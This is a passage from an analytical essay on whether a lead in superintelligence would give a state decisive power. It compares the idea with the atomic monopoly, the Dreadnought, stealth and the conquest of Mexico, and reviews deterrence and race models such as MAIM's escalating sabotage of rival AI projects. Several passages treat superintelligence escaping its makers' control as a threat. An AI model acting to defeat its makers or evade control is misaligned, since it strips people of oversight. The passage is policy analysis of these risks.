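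Truman sent about 60 B-29s to Britain as a warning, although none of them could carry an atomic bomb. Britain and the United States supplied West Berlin by air for eleven months. Soviet fighters harassed the transport planes but did not shoot them down, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 without getting what he wanted.

The American nuclear monopoly did not stop Stalin from challenging the United States, but it may have limited how far he went. Soviet exhaustion may also explain his restraint. The university lecture *Sword and Shield* notes that Stalin had cut his army from 12 million soldiers in 1945 to just over 3 million in 1947. American officials knew that the Soviet economy was in serious trouble, and Dean Acheson, a hawkish senior diplomat, thought the Soviets would not start a war unless they were out of their minds.

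The monopoly also did not push back Soviet power. During the same four years, Stalin tightened his control over Eastern Europe, including Czechoslovakia, where communists seized power in February 1948. *NSC 68*, the National Security Council's secret review of American strategy from April 1950, admitted that Western military strength had not led Moscow to relax its pressure. It also stated that the United States was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force an agreement. Because the United States hardly tried to exploit its monopoly, the case is limited evidence of how much a monopoly could achieve.

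### Do nuclear weapons make threats more effective?

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Standoffs*, studied 210 occasions between 1918 and 2001 when one or more states threatened force to make another change its behaviour or give something up. They counted a threat as a success only if the target met every demand and the threatening state did not have to use force.

Sechser and Fuhrmann found that threats by states with nuclear weapons succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 32% for threats by states without them. When the threatening state had nuclear weapons and its target did not, the success rate was 16%. After allowing for factors such as conventional strength and the stakes, they found no statistically reliable difference between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

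They give three reasons why nuclear weapons do so little to help a state coerce others. The weapons are bad at seizing territory or freeing hostages, because they may destroy what their owner wants. Using one would turn much of the world against the user. And a state making demands is rarely fighting for its own survival, so its target doubts that the state would accept that backlash. In 1982 Argentina refused to leave the Falkland Islands, although Britain had nuclear weapons and Argentina had none.

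Matthew Kroenig, Hans Noel and Miriam Krieger used the same data to reach nearly the opposite conclusion in Good Authority's *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* (2014). They point out that the success rate leaves out how often states make threats. Since 1945, nuclear states have made a threat in about one of every 1,000 opportunities, and other states in about one of every 16,000. Per opportunity, nuclear states succeeded about 14 times as often as other states. No nuclear state ever threatened another whose nuclear arsenal was larger.

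The objection is fair, but the factor of 14 probably overstates the effect of the weapons. When every pair of countries counts as an opportunity for a threat, most non-nuclear pairs are like Bolivia and Nepal, which have nothing to fight about. The United States and the Soviet Union would have made more threats than most countries even without the bomb. Nuclear states did not save their threats for the hardest disputes, which would have lowered their success rate. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that only 51% of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72% for other states.

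Few of these threats were nuclear. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) found only ten threats since 1945 that demanded a change and at least hinted at nuclear use. About 30% succeeded. They argue that a state which expects a nuclear threat and stays in the crisis anyway has already decided that the issue is worth the risk, so the size of the arsenals does not predict who gives in. If the threat is a surprise, the target has to reconsider, and a large nuclear advantage can then matter. Their example is Japan, which surrendered within days of the atomic bombings in 1945, although the Soviet Union had also just attacked it. The published version, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026), keeps this distinction between expected and surprise threats.

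This theory suggests that a powerful new weapon could help a state coerce a rival, because the first demonstration would come as a surprise. But the only clear case that supports it is the atomic bombing of Japan, which was already losing the war and could not retaliate in kind. Later targets would know about the weapon before they entered a crisis.

Superintelligence would also avoid some of the bomb's weaknesses. It might disable a port or an air force without destroying a city, which would make threats more believable. Even believable threats may fail, however. Sechser and Fuhrmann's list of failed threats includes the American demands on Iraq in 1990 and on the Taliban in 2001. The United States had accurate conventional weapons and was plainly willing to use them, but both targets refused its demands and it had to fight.

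### Dreadnought, stealth and guided bombs

HMS Dreadnought entered service in December 1906. It had ten heavy guns where earlier battleships usually had four, and new turbine engines made it faster than any of them. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* points out that the ship mostly combined existing technology, and that Japan and the United States had thought of an all-big-gun battleship first, but Britain finished one sooner.

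Germany had no equivalent to Britain's Dreadnought until the Nassau entered service in October 1909. For more than two years of that lead, the Dreadnought was Britain's only such battleship, and Britain had four when the Nassau arrived. The new design also made Britain's large fleet of older battleships obsolete, which gave Germany a chance to compete from a more equal start.

Britain's navy chief, Admiral John Fisher, suggested destroying the German fleet in harbour before it grew too strong, but King Edward VII told him he must be mad. Germany refused to discuss naval limits in 1907 and sped up its building programme in 1908. Britain was still ahead by roughly three to two in 1914, thanks to its shipyards and its willingness to pay. It could blockade Germany during the First World War because it had built more ships, not because it had been first.

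The American lead in stealth aircraft lasted far longer. The F-117, which is hard to see on radar, became operational in 1983, and China did not have a stealth fighter in service until 2017. Modern weapons this complex are very hard to copy. But the United States built only 59 production F-117s, and in 1999 a Serbian crew shot one down with a missile system from the 1960s.

Guided bombs were easier to copy but took longer to spread through the American forces. American pilots attacked the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam hundreds of times before laser-guided bombs brought it down in 1972. North Vietnam still won the war three years later. Only about 8% of the bombs that American aircraft dropped on Iraq in 1991 were guided, compared with about two-thirds in 2003. According to The Diplomat, these weapons are a better modern parallel to the Dreadnought than stealth is, because they combine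 existing parts, as the Dreadnought did, and China has mastered them more fully than stealth.

With both technologies, the United States defeated Iraq, Serbia and the Taliban quickly and with few losses. None of them had nuclear weapons.

### The conquest of Mexico

The Modern War Institute quotes a prediction that the only country with superintelligence could overwhelm others as the Spanish conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, 16 horses, steel swords and a few cannon. Two years later he conquered the Aztec capital, and Spain ruled Mexico for three centuries.

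Technology was only part of the reason the Spanish defeated the Aztecs. In 1520 the Aztecs drove them out of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, and killed hundreds of them. Smallpox, which the Europeans had brought, then killed a large share of the defenders. When Cortés returned in 1521, he had fewer than 1,000 Spaniards but tens of thousands of local allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, a state that had long fought the Aztecs. The siege still took nearly three months.

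The Aztecs had no time to catch up with Spanish weapons. They fixed captured swords to poles to use against cavalry, but they could not make steel or breed horses. The Mapuche of southern Chile, who had more time, learned to ride, drove the Spanish from most of their territory around 1600, and stayed independent until the 1880s. So even a lead of many centuries produced lasting conquest only where the victims could not adapt, and where disease and local allies helped the invaders.

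The leader in AI could offer a rival's neighbours protection or wealth in return for their help, as Cortés did with the Tlaxcalans. But unlike the Aztecs, a modern great power already understands the leader's technology in principle, has factories of its own and may have nuclear weapons.

### Victory without control

Defeating an army is a different task from getting a population to accept a new government. Kabul fell in November 2001, about five weeks after American bombing began, and Baghdad fell three weeks after the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. The Taliban retook Kabul in 2021, after twenty years of war. In Iraq the United States faced years of insurgency, withdrew in 2011 and sent troops back in 2014. Weisiger argues that the United States failed to impose the governments it wanted for reasons other than a lack of military capacity.

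Weisiger extends this to nuclear weapons. States with nuclear weapons have often struggled against opponents without them, so even a country with a secure nuclear monopoly might not win most everyday disputes. The ability to destroy another country's cities is of little use to a government that wants better terms from it on fishing rights or tariffs. A monopoly would matter most in conflicts over survival, which are rare.

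Superintelligence might achieve more than earlier weapons monopolies because it could automate the control of a population as well as combat. Occupations need a lot of people. A common rule of thumb is 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants, which would have meant about 540,000 for Iraq's 27 million people. American forces there peaked at about 170,000. If a $30,000 robot could do a soldier's job on patrol, 540,000 of them would cost about $16 billion, compared with the at least $800 billion the United States spent on the war.

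Surveillance used to need even more people. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and well over 100,000 informers to watch 16 million citizens. AI could read every message and track every face without any informers, and might identify the organisers of a revolt before they met. China already uses cameras, phone checks and software to help control Xinjiang, though it also relies on large numbers of police and on mass detention.

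The case for automated persuasion is weaker. Weisiger doubts that any message could convince people to act against their core interests. People who suspected that every friendly argument came from the occupier's AI might resist more fiercely. An AI that someone had trusted for years could be far more persuasive than a leaflet, but people in an occupied country would have good reason to distrust one the occupier supplied.

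The reply seems strong for a ruthless state that wants obedience and doesn't care about consent. It is weaker for a democracy that wants to leave behind a friendly government, as the United States wanted to in Iraq and Afghanistan. Robots could keep order while they stayed, but the new government would still need support after they left. Against a nuclear power, the question arises only after the leader has dealt with retaliation.

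### Where the nuclear analogy fails

The government owned the Manhattan Project, whereas most AI belongs to companies that build it for commercial customers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at under $50 billion and current investment in AI data centres at over $400 billion. Truman could decide alone what to do with the bomb, but a president today may have to bargain with the company that owns the leading model. Foreign customers can also buy that company's products and learn from them, which they could not do with the atomic bomb in 1946.

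AI also has far more uses than nuclear weapons, which do little for their owners in peacetime except deter and threaten. A state with better AI could design drugs, run factories and expand its economy, and so become much stronger than its rivals without threatening anyone. We can't judge that kind of advantage from the low success rate of nuclear threats. It may appear slowly, however, whereas the Modern War Institute notes that the effect of Hiroshima was immediate.

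A rival may start a nuclear programme in secret, but a test is hard to hide. In 1949 American and British aircraft collected radioactive dust from the Soviet explosion on paper filters. Even then, some senior officials in Washington did not want to believe that the American monopoly was over. AI improves continuously, so there may be no equivalent event to detect, and two governments could disagree for months about which was ahead.

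Continuous improvement in AI also makes it harder to say how much capability a follower needs to be secure. The American nuclear stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The Soviet Union had far fewer but could still deter an attack, because a few hundred surviving warheads would have been enough to destroy American cities. AI may have no such minimum, since a model that protects a country's networks this year may be nearly useless against next year's best attacker.

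The largest difference between the atomic monopoly and a lead in AI is that AI may speed up its own development. Owning atomic bombs did not make American physicists better at research, and their progress after 1945 did not make a first bomb harder for the Soviet Union to build. An AI leader's research could keep accelerating. A rival on the same path would then stay the same number of months behind, but the amount of research separating them would grow.

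## What rivals may do before the advantage matures

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it began operating. Iraq was years away from a bomb, but Israel's government chose to accept the consequences of attacking then rather than risk facing a nuclear-armed Iraq later. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage from AI faces the same choice. The rival could promise not to use the advantage, but nobody could enforce that promise once the rival was strong enough to break it. So the weaker state may act early, even if the weapon it fears would never have worked.

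### When an early attack pays

Pruet and colleagues imagine two states, one of which is permanently behind in AI. The leader can race ahead or accept an agreement that keeps the two roughly equal. The follower can wait or try to cripple the leader's AI. If AI's benefits arrive gradually, attacking leaves the follower worse off, and the result of waiting is tolerable. If they arrive abruptly, an attack may be the less bad choice.

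Pruet and colleagues give no numbers, so the payoffs below are invented. Zero represents today's balance of power. Each side loses 30 points if there is an attack, which has a 50% chance of cancelling the leader's advantage. The leader values dominance at 50 points, but the follower counts being dominated as a loss of 100, because states usually fear conquest more than they want to conquer.

| Outcome | Leader | Follower |
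|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 5 | 5 |
| Gradual benefits, leader races, follower waits | 10 | −10 |
| Gradual benefits, leader races, follower attacks | −25 | −35 |
| Abrupt benefits, leader races, follower waits | 50 | −100 |
| Abrupt benefits, leader races, follower attacks | −5 | −80 |

If the benefits arrive gradually, the follower waits, so the leader races and there is no war. If they arrive abruptly, the follower attacks if the leader races. A leader that foresees this should accept the agreement, since racing would leave it with a payoff of −5 instead of 5. But if the leader thinks the follower is bluffing, it races and war breaks out.

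In general, if the follower expects to lose $D$ by waiting, and an attack costs it $c$ and has a chance $q$ of preventing the loss, it attacks when

$$qD > c.$$

Here that means any expected loss above 60 points. A follower that doesn't know which kind of benefits to expect should attack if it thinks abrupt ones are more than 56% likely.

The incentives to attack depend heavily on whether the follower is permanently behind. The United States leads China by perhaps six to nine months. If an attack set American companies back a year, China would be ahead, and the United States would have a reason to attack. China could also wait and catch up. Karl Mueller of RAND, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then make better use of it. Sabotage would destroy research that China hoped to copy.

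Pruet and colleagues also describe "spiky AI", which is extraordinary in a few areas and ordinary in others. This is closest to the situation in 2026, when AI has improved much faster at hacking and mathematics than at laboratory work. A follower might then fear for its networks without fearing for its survival, which could justify sabotage but hardly a war.

The leader may also be tempted to fight. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether AGI could lead states to fight to secure its advantages for themselves as well as to deny them to rivals.

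### The rival's options

The judgements in this table are rough, and assume that the rival is a nuclear power with capable intelligence services.

| Option | Cost | Visibility | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| More nuclear weapons | Very high | Satellites can see silos and launchers | Years |
| Launch on warning | Little money, but a false alarm could start a nuclear war | Partly visible | Months, if warning sensors exist |
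| Theft of models | Low | Hidden if it succeeds | Months of preparation, then hours |
| Covert sabotage | Low | Hidden at first | Months of preparation |
| Attack on data centres | Possibly a major war | Obvious | Hours, but only before the advantage matures |
| Alliances | Concessions to partners | Mostly public | Years |
| Treaty | Giving up the chance to win | Public, with inspections | Probably years |

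Theft is the most attractive option because it gives the rival the technology instead of only delaying the leader. The rival would probably also take steps to protect its nuclear weapons, since it can do both without admitting that it is afraid.

Rivals could guard against their worst fear, a first strike that destroys their nuclear forces, by building more warheads or adopting launch on warning, which means firing before the attacker's warheads land. Neither step would protect them from hacking, economic decline or defeat in a conventional war. An alliance could help with those threats by pooling chips, factories and raw materials, but it would still need one member with good AI. Some rivals might prefer the leader's offer of protection.

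Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, even though data centres are large, fixed and use a lot of electricity. A rival might need to destroy only the few largest sites, but copies of the models and the people who built them would probably survive. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret weapons programme.

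### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a strategy for keeping the peace through the threat of sabotage. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence, so no state tries. This is the abrupt case in the table of payoffs, where the follower's threat makes restraint the leader's best choice.

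The scheme has several levels of escalation:

1. Spies find out what the leading project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers quietly spoil its training runs, so that the new model is worse than it should be.
3. The rival openly attacks the power supply or cooling of data centres with cyberweapons.
4. It bombs the data centres.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make these steps clear in advance. They also propose building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and using inspections to distinguish ordinary AI work from a bid for dominance.

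*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents for sabotage, including Allied operations against Germany's nuclear programme in the Second World War and American cyberattacks on Iran's and North Korea's. Iran soon replaced its damaged centrifuges, and North Korea has nuclear weapons today. Sabotage mostly delays a programme, but in AI a delay might be enough, because a few spoiled training runs could use up a seven-month lead.

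Critics doubt that a rival could tell when to act. Much of the progress would happen inside data centres, and Pruet and colleagues think some of it may be essentially impossible to see from outside. Suppose two states each review their intelligence every month, with a 1% chance each time of wrongly concluding that the other is about to break out. Over five years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 45% for each state and 70% for the two together.

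There is also no obvious red line. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", unevenly across fields. The point at which AI takes over AI research is one possible threshold, but AI already writes most of the software at the leading companies. A rival would have to decide how much automation was too much, and the leader could stop just short of that amount or hide how much it had automated.

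Escalation is the most serious problem. In the Cold War, each side could wait because enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. Under MAIM, a state is safe only if it acts before its rival finishes building superintelligence, and Mazarr and two RAND colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The threat of attack also gives the leader a reason to hurry, since it might be able to block the attack if it finished early. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over racing, but warns that if projects become hard to sabotage, the threat of missile strikes will be the only deterrent left.

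The levels of escalation address part of this criticism. A state needs much less evidence to sabotage a training run than to start a war, and sabotage prompted by a false alarm need not be a disaster. Covert sabotage seems likely whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a doctrine, but a threat to bomb another nuclear power's data centres is much less credible.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China instead promise not to attack each other's AI, while improving their intelligence gathering and making their societies and data centres harder to disrupt. Frelinger and Mueller also favour resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). Their strategy is not meant to win the race or to slow it.

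Resilience works by lowering $q$. If an attack had only a 25% chance of success, the follower in the example would need to expect a loss of more than 120 points before attacking, so even abrupt benefits would not justify an attack. But the same protection would also free the leader to race. A government can't fully pursue both MAIM and resilience, because MAIM depends on rivals being able to disable data centres and resilience is meant to prevent that.

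### Does a race defeat itself?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant the two assumptions that motivate a race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act mainly to survive. They argue that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

A state racing to build superintelligence faces three dangers. The first is war, because a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack before the project is finished. The second is loss of control, because a system able to defeat every army could also defeat its makers. The system would give a decisive advantage only if it improved very quickly, and that would leave little time to learn how to control it. The third is that whoever controlled the system could overpower the rest of the country, so American democracy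 could end even if the United States won the race. If a state had an independent 80% chance of avoiding each danger, it would have only a 51% chance of avoiding all three.

Better security would not solve the first problem. If spies can steal the research, the rival keeps up and the race achieves little, but stopping them gives the rival more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see three ways out of this dilemma, none of them attractive: the rival hasn't noticed how important superintelligence is, the leader hides its progress, or the race is so close that the rival still hopes to win. In that last case, the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

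One analysis concludes that states face a trust dilemma, in which each wants to hold back from racing as long as the other does. In its illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too.

That low threshold depends on how little they think a lone winner gains. If the prize for racing alone is $x$ instead of 2, the necessary level of trust is

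$$p > \frac{1}{11-x}.$$

With a prize of 8, a state should hold back only if it is at least 33% sure that its rival will too. With a prize of 9.5, it needs to be at least 67% sure. At 10 or more, it should race whatever its rival does.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from such a game, in which cooperation produces the most economic growth but each side does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. Adding wonder weapons or pre-emptive strikes makes the contest less stable. But when Root adds shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control, cooperation becomes possible. The disagreement with Katzke and Futerman is therefore mainly about the payoffs, especially how bad it would be to win.

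The case for racing assumes that winning would be very good. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a small lead could grow rapidly once AI automates AI research, and how the leader could then interfere with its rivals' projects. If the lead grew in secret over a few months, rivals might have no chance to attack. That would weaken Katzke and Futerman's argument about war but strengthen their argument about control, because faster improvement would leave less time to make the system safe.

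Racers can also reply that holding back doesn't make a rival hold back. Katzke and Futerman give a supporting example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise. If the United States considers both outcomes equally terrible, it should go ahead. It should hold back only if it is more than 90% sure that China won't build superintelligence, a far stricter threshold than the 11% in Katzke and Futerman's game. The example leaves out war and the danger to democracy, which would lower the 90% threshold, but it shows how much the decision depends on verification.

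Katzke and Futerman are optimistic that states could verify an agreement on superintelligence. They argue that a superintelligence project would stand out from ordinary AI because it would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see. Inspections would also expose few secrets, because the economy would not yet depend on the project. They borrow their two criteria, whether a technology's uses can be told apart and how much else depends on it, from Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. In Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic about AI in general. They argue that civilian and military AI look alike and are both deeply embedded in other systems, so inspections strict enough to catch cheating would also expose secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI recognisable, for example by running it on different hardware.

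Superintelligence does not look like much of an exception in 2026. Companies train their best models for paying customers, and the first superintelligence may be their next product. A limit on the size of training runs would be easier to check than a ban on trying to build superintelligence, but the limit would gradually become less effective as algorithms improved.

Katzke and Futerman argue persuasively that a race is dangerous for anyone who believes superintelligence will be decisive, but less convincingly that governments could easily avoid one. A government that expects only a useful advantage has little reason to accept the burdens of either a race or a strict treaty.

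### What leaders believe

Mueller argues that AI can cause a war only if it gives leaders a reason to fight and deterrence then fails. Both depend on what leaders believe, so a breakthrough that nobody notices would not provoke an attack. But a government that thinks its rival will soon be capable of a disarming nuclear strike could attack even if such a strike is impossible.

Mueller describes three ways to prevent an attack: make it likely to fail, threaten to punish it, or make peace more attractive. Punishment is a weak deterrent if the attacker expects to stay anonymous. It is also weak if the victim can only retaliate against the attacker's AI projects, because a state that is losing the race may gladly sacrifice its own projects to stop a better one. Mueller also advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. Companies looking for investors have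 the opposite incentive, and their claims get more attention than the government's.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist who contributed to the same collection, thinks the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives. Governments can't count algorithms as they once counted missiles, so they assume the worst about each other. If AGI arrived sooner, and rivals could see roughly how far everyone had got, it might even help leaders predict how a crisis would unfold. Kreps assumes states will reveal some signs of progress, such as test results and computing power. In 2025 she expected AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, which now looks far too long.

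Miles Brundage, who writes on AI policy, sees speed itself as the danger. Companies under pressure have already cut the time they allow for outside safety tests from months to weeks or days. Governments in the Cold War had years to set up hotlines and learn each other's limits, but AI could change the balance of power in weeks. He worries about pre-emptive war and about a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides escalate faster than people can stop them.

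They disagree partly about whether a short, intense danger is worse than a long, mild one. A 2% annual risk of war over ten years gives a total risk of 18%, while a 15% annual risk over two years gives 28%. Cutting the dangerous period from ten years to two would reduce the total only if the annual risk stayed below about 10%. Nobody knows these rates, but a race fast enough to shorten the period that much would probably also be secretive, and Kreps's argument depends on openness. Brundage's argument seems to fit the current race better.

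### How Washington and Beijing behave

American officials often talk as if AI will be decisive. In its January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon accepts imperfect alignment for the sake of speed, and one of its officials spoke of "decisive military superiority" when its AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in November. Americans may understand that the new name covers ordinary software, but a worried analyst in Beijing might not. Mueller warns about this kind of misunderstanding.

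The government's actions are less consistent. It has left private companies to develop frontier models and sell them around the world. In December 2025 Donald Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, an AI chip one generation behind its best. In 2026 the Pentagon spent nearly seven months removing Anthropic's products over terms of use. A government convinced that a lead of months would decide the next century would probably have done none of these things. The National Security Agency's secret tests of unreleased models, and its reported request to pause cryptography research, show more concern, but about specific dangers rather than a general race.

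China's government acts even less as if it expected a single decisive moment. Mazarr writes that most reports on official thinking there describe a gradual contest, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 fits this description because it sets targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI. Chinese companies also let anyone download most of their leading models, which the government would probably not allow if it saw them as a decisive weapon. China is expanding its nuclear arsenal quickly, but the expansion began before AI looked like a threat to the arsenal, so it is weak evidence of Chinese views on superintelligence.

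Secret programmes could make either country's public behaviour misleading, and Chinese decisions are especially hard to observe. Mazarr thinks attitudes could change if one profound threshold seemed near. Warning signs would include China ending open releases of its best models, the United States taking over an AI company or stopping chip sales entirely, and either country moving its data centres underground.
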